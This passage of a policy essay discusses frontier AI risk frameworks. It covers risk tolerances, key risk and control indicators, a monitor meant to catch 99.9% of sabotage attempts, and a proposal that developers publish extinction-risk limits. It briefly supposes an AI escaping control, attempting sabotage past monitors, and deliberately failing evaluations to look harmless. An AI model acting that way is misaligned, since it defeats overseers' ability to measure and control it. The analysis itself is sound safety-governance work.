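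Other researchers have tried to connect a limit to things developers can measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that companies first state how much risk is acceptable, use this to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, since risk estimates are unreliable. The 2025 framework by Campos and others, which Stelling and colleagues used as their benchmark, also covers how a company should identify risks, reduce them and govern itself. Its component on analysing and evaluating risk includes three steps:

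1. The company states a **risk tolerance**, such as a one in a million chance per year that its AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe.
2. It chooses a **key risk indicator**, which measures danger. For example, the AI might succeed at half of a set of sabotage tasks.
3. It pairs this with a **key control indicator**, which measures protection. For example, a monitor might have to catch 99.9% of sabotage attempts.

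If the AI reaches the risk indicator and the monitor misses its target, the company has to pause. Companies already do something like the second and third steps. It is harder to explain why catching 99.9% of attempts keeps the risk below one in a million. If the AI made 1,000 attempts a year, the monitor would miss one on average. The company would need to show that a missed attempt leads to catastrophe less than once in a million times. It would also need to know that the AI hadn't deliberately failed the sabotage tasks to look harmless.

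Ziosi and colleagues help explain why nobody can yet estimate the risk from loss of control well. They divide the open problems in managing AI risk into those where the science is unsettled, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people know what to do but haven't done it. Failing to name a responsible executive is a problem of the last kind, and a law could fix it quickly. Estimating the risk of losing control depends on unsettled science, because there are no past catastrophes to count and no agreed way to break the event into steps.

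If a law required companies to give a single number for extinction risk, they would probably choose one that satisfied the law. It would be better to require a range, the reasoning behind it, and estimates from independent critics. If a company put the yearly risk of extinction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the estimate would be very imprecise, but the public would learn that the company could not rule out a 1% risk, a fact that the word "unlikely" can hide.

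### A safety goal drawn from these rules

A stricter version of the existing rules might read: "Before training an AGI, a developer must publish the highest probability of human extinction it will accept and the test results that would make it stop. Nobody may use the AGI, even inside the company, until an independent body agrees that this limit is strict enough and that the evidence shows the risk is within it."

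Before deployment, the developer could show that it had published its limit in time, run the tests and not changed the criteria after seeing the results. An auditor could confirm this from dated documents and test logs. The independent body would have a much harder job, because passing the tests would be evidence that the system meets the limit on extinction only to the extent that someone could explain how the tests relate to extinction risk.
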